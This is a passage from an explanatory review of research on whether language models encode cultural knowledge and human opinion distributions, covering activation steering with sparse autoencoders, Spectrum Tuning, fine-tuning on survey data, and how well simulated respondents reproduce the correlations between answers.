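Changing a model's internal activity tests hidden knowledge more directly, because it adds no information to the prompt and requires no retraining. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Many features have a recognizable meaning. For example, one responds to olives and olive oil, and is especially active in text about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

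The researchers collected 4,334 statements about customs in 22 countries and recorded which features each statement activated. They kept the features that best indicated the country and averaged their activity over each country's statements. To steer toward a country, they subtracted the average of the other countries, translated the result back into the model's internal activity, and added it while the model wrote:

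new activity = old activity + α × (target country − average of the others)

Here α sets the steering strength. In the researchers' invented example with three features, Japan scores 4.67 for rice, 0 for baseball and 1.67 for tea, the United States scores 0, 4.33 and 0, and the United Kingdom scores 0, 0 and 5. Steering toward Japan would raise rice by 4.67 and lower baseball by 2.17. It would also lower tea by 0.83, even though the Japanese statements mention tea, because the British statements mention it more. The method emphasizes what sets a country apart, so it could produce a stereotype even when every feature is accurate.

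The experiment tested steering on creative requests, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, with two language models judging the responses. In Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country beat a prompt that began "I am from [country]" in 48 percent of comparisons of cultural faithfulness and lost in 24 percent. The judges also rated the steered response's cultural details as rarer in 53 percent of comparisons, and the prompted response's in 17 percent. Adding steering to the prompt beat the prompt alone in 55 percent of faithfulness comparisons. The model therefore had cultural details available that the prompt had not brought out.

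The benefit depended on the country. For Thailand, steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three. For Egypt it won five and lost 11, but when the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost five. The researchers can't explain why steering needed the country's name in the prompt for Egypt and Israel.

Larger models gained more, which the researchers attribute to their greater capacity. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, steering won the comparison of rarity by only 37 to 29 percent. A larger model may well store more uncommon details for steering to bring out, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the researchers changed the activity at every layer, 42 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 26 in the smaller one. The larger model gained less when they used bigger autoencoders and could steer it only at every fourth layer.

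The choice of α also favored steering, because for each country the researchers used the smallest α at which the judges' cultural score was higher than with the ordinary prompt. The tests concern details in stories, so they can't show whether a model knows how many Egyptians hold a particular opinion.

### Training a model to vary its answers

Fine-tuning can test whether a model knows opinion distributions if the training teaches it to express distributions and the test uses questions it hasn't trained on. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built training data from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, people's preferences between chatbot replies, and random draws from known distributions. Each example describes a person or process, then lists several of its outputs in random order.

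The model learns only from predicting the outputs. It predicts the first output from the description alone, so, like Centaur, it does best by assigning each possible answer a probability equal to its true frequency. It can then use earlier outputs to narrow its later predictions. For instance, if a person has already given several conservative answers, the model should assign a higher probability to further conservative answers.

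The table compares three base models before and after this training, along with the developers' instruction-tuned versions, on separate test datasets. The first three columns give the Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's answers on GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better. This measure is related to KL divergence but is always finite. The last three columns show how often a model correctly predicted a World Values Survey respondent's answer after seeing some of that person's other answers.

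| | Divergence: base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned | Accuracy: base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

Spectrum Tuning matched or improved on the base models' distributions, while instruction tuning made them much worse. Accuracy for individuals hardly changed by comparison, so most of the difference was in how confidently the models answered. All these results use token probabilities, which put instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage.

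The best evidence that knowledge survives post-training comes from applying Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models instead of base models. This reduced their average divergence across seven datasets from 0.228 to 0.069, the same result Spectrum Tuning achieved from the base models. Instruction tuning had evidently not erased what the models needed to predict these distributions.

But the resulting models score lower than ordinary assistants on standard ability tests, and they often don't follow specific instructions, such as a length limit. The study used one model per family, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Sorensen and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

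In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained base models on surveys. Their dataset, SubPOP, pairs 3,229 questions from Pew polls with the answer shares of 22 American groups. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities and those shares. They then tested the models on OpinionQA questions outside the training data and on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the models' answer distributions and people's.

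| | OpinionQA: before | After | General Social Survey: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

Before training, the smallest Llama was barely better than assigning equal shares to every answer. Afterward, it did better on both surveys than the 70-billion-parameter model had before training. Training reduced the difference between the two models on OpinionQA from 0.035 to 0.012, which suggests that much of the larger model's initial advantage came from being better at expressing distributions. But the two models come from different generations. The two Llama 2 models make a fairer comparison, and the difference between them was small both before and after training.

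A smaller distance could mean only that the model had learned how Americans in general answer polls. To check this, Suh and colleagues compared its predictions for one education level with the answers of people at every other level. People's answers differ more the further apart their education levels are, and the trained Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern, while the base model did not. Training had included only two of the six education levels, so the model's predictions for the other four must have relied on what it learned before this training. This is good evidence of improved steerability, though only for groups within the United States.

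More survey data would probably help. A quarter of the training set produced about three quarters of the improvement, and the remaining data gradually added the rest. The researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral's distance down to 0.07, still more than twice the 0.031 that sampling error alone produces between groups of real respondents.

### Right shares, wrong relations

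All these methods score one question at a time, so a model could match the share of people who give each answer to every question and still describe a population that doesn't exist. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) uses the example of life satisfaction and happiness. Suppose 60 percent of people say they are satisfied with their lives and 60 percent say they are happy. The table shows three populations with these shares.

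| | Both | Satisfied only | Happy only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.58 |
| Model A | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% | 0 |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | −0.67 |

On each question, both models' answers have the same distribution as people's answers (a total variation distance of 0). But a charity that used Model A to estimate how many people are both unhappy and dissatisfied would get about half the true number, and with Model B it would get zero.

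Sampling each answer separately from a group's shares produces Model A's error, because each draw ignores the other answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses this procedure as a baseline, sampling from real people's shares. Of the baselines, it matches distributions best and correlations worst.

Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the relations between people's answers to 175 World Values Survey questions. For every pair of questions, they calculated how the average answers of ten groups (such as Germans, women and conservatives) rise and fall together, then compared the model's pattern with the human one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, persona prompts scored 0.158 and the model fine-tuned on text from each group scored 0.090, even though the fine-tuned model had better matched the share of each group choosing each answer. Two random halves of the human data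 matched each other at 0.999.

The test uses ten group averages, so it can show whether groups that value religion also value obedience, but not whether the same people value both. Both methods used a single small model, Phi-3 Mini, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

Another structural error can occur within a single question, when a model misrepresents which groups resemble each other. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by dividing World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. For each of four questions, it measured how far apart every pair of groups was in the survey and in the model's answers, then correlated the two sets of distances.

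The median correlation was 0.06, although the models' answers for each group had a median accuracy of 0.83. A baseline that gave every group the same average answer was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests, so high accuracy required no knowledge of how groups differ. In nine tests of unmodified models, answers differed more between groups than they did in the survey, but the correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one.

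Sampling noise in the human data must account for some of this low correlation. If each national survey had about 1,700 respondents, the groups would average fewer than 40 people, so the measured distances between them would be noisy. Even a perfect model would then score below 1, though noise seems unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.06.

da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on Mexican survey answers. In the tests that sampled full answers, this moved the models' average closer to the real Mexican average by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their combined score for accuracy, variation and structure within Mexico fell by 0.002. The models had become more Mexican on average without representing differences among Mexicans any better.

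Training on whole questionnaires can fix much of the problem. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict the share of people who give each answer to a question, and another to answer the questions in sequence with its earlier answers as input. The second model fills out 16 questionnaires for each simulated respondent. The method then selects some questionnaires more often than others until the shares match the first model's predictions, without changing any individual answer.

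They tested this on European Social Survey questions about personal values, in countries left out of training. The second column below gives the error in Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions and usually ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training method (Qwen3.5 9B) | Error in shares | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.493 |
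| Questions in sequence | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Combined method | 0.014 | 0.028 |

Training on one question at a time, as SubPOP does, produced accurate shares, but each simulated respondent's answers were barely consistent with one another. The combined method had the lowest alpha error in all 12 comparisons. It needs complete questionnaires from real people, but in a smaller test, 1,000 questionnaires were enough for most of the gain. The study used only two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether larger models need less of this training.

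Simulated people can also be too coherent. Suchecki and Florès found that their synthetic respondents' answers varied in fewer independent ways than real people's, as if the models applied a consistent rule to a few facts about each person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar results, along with a study in which models predicted the average association between two attitudes fairly well when asked about it directly. Models may therefore have learned how opinions go together and how common each one is, without reproducing either in the answers of the people they simulate.
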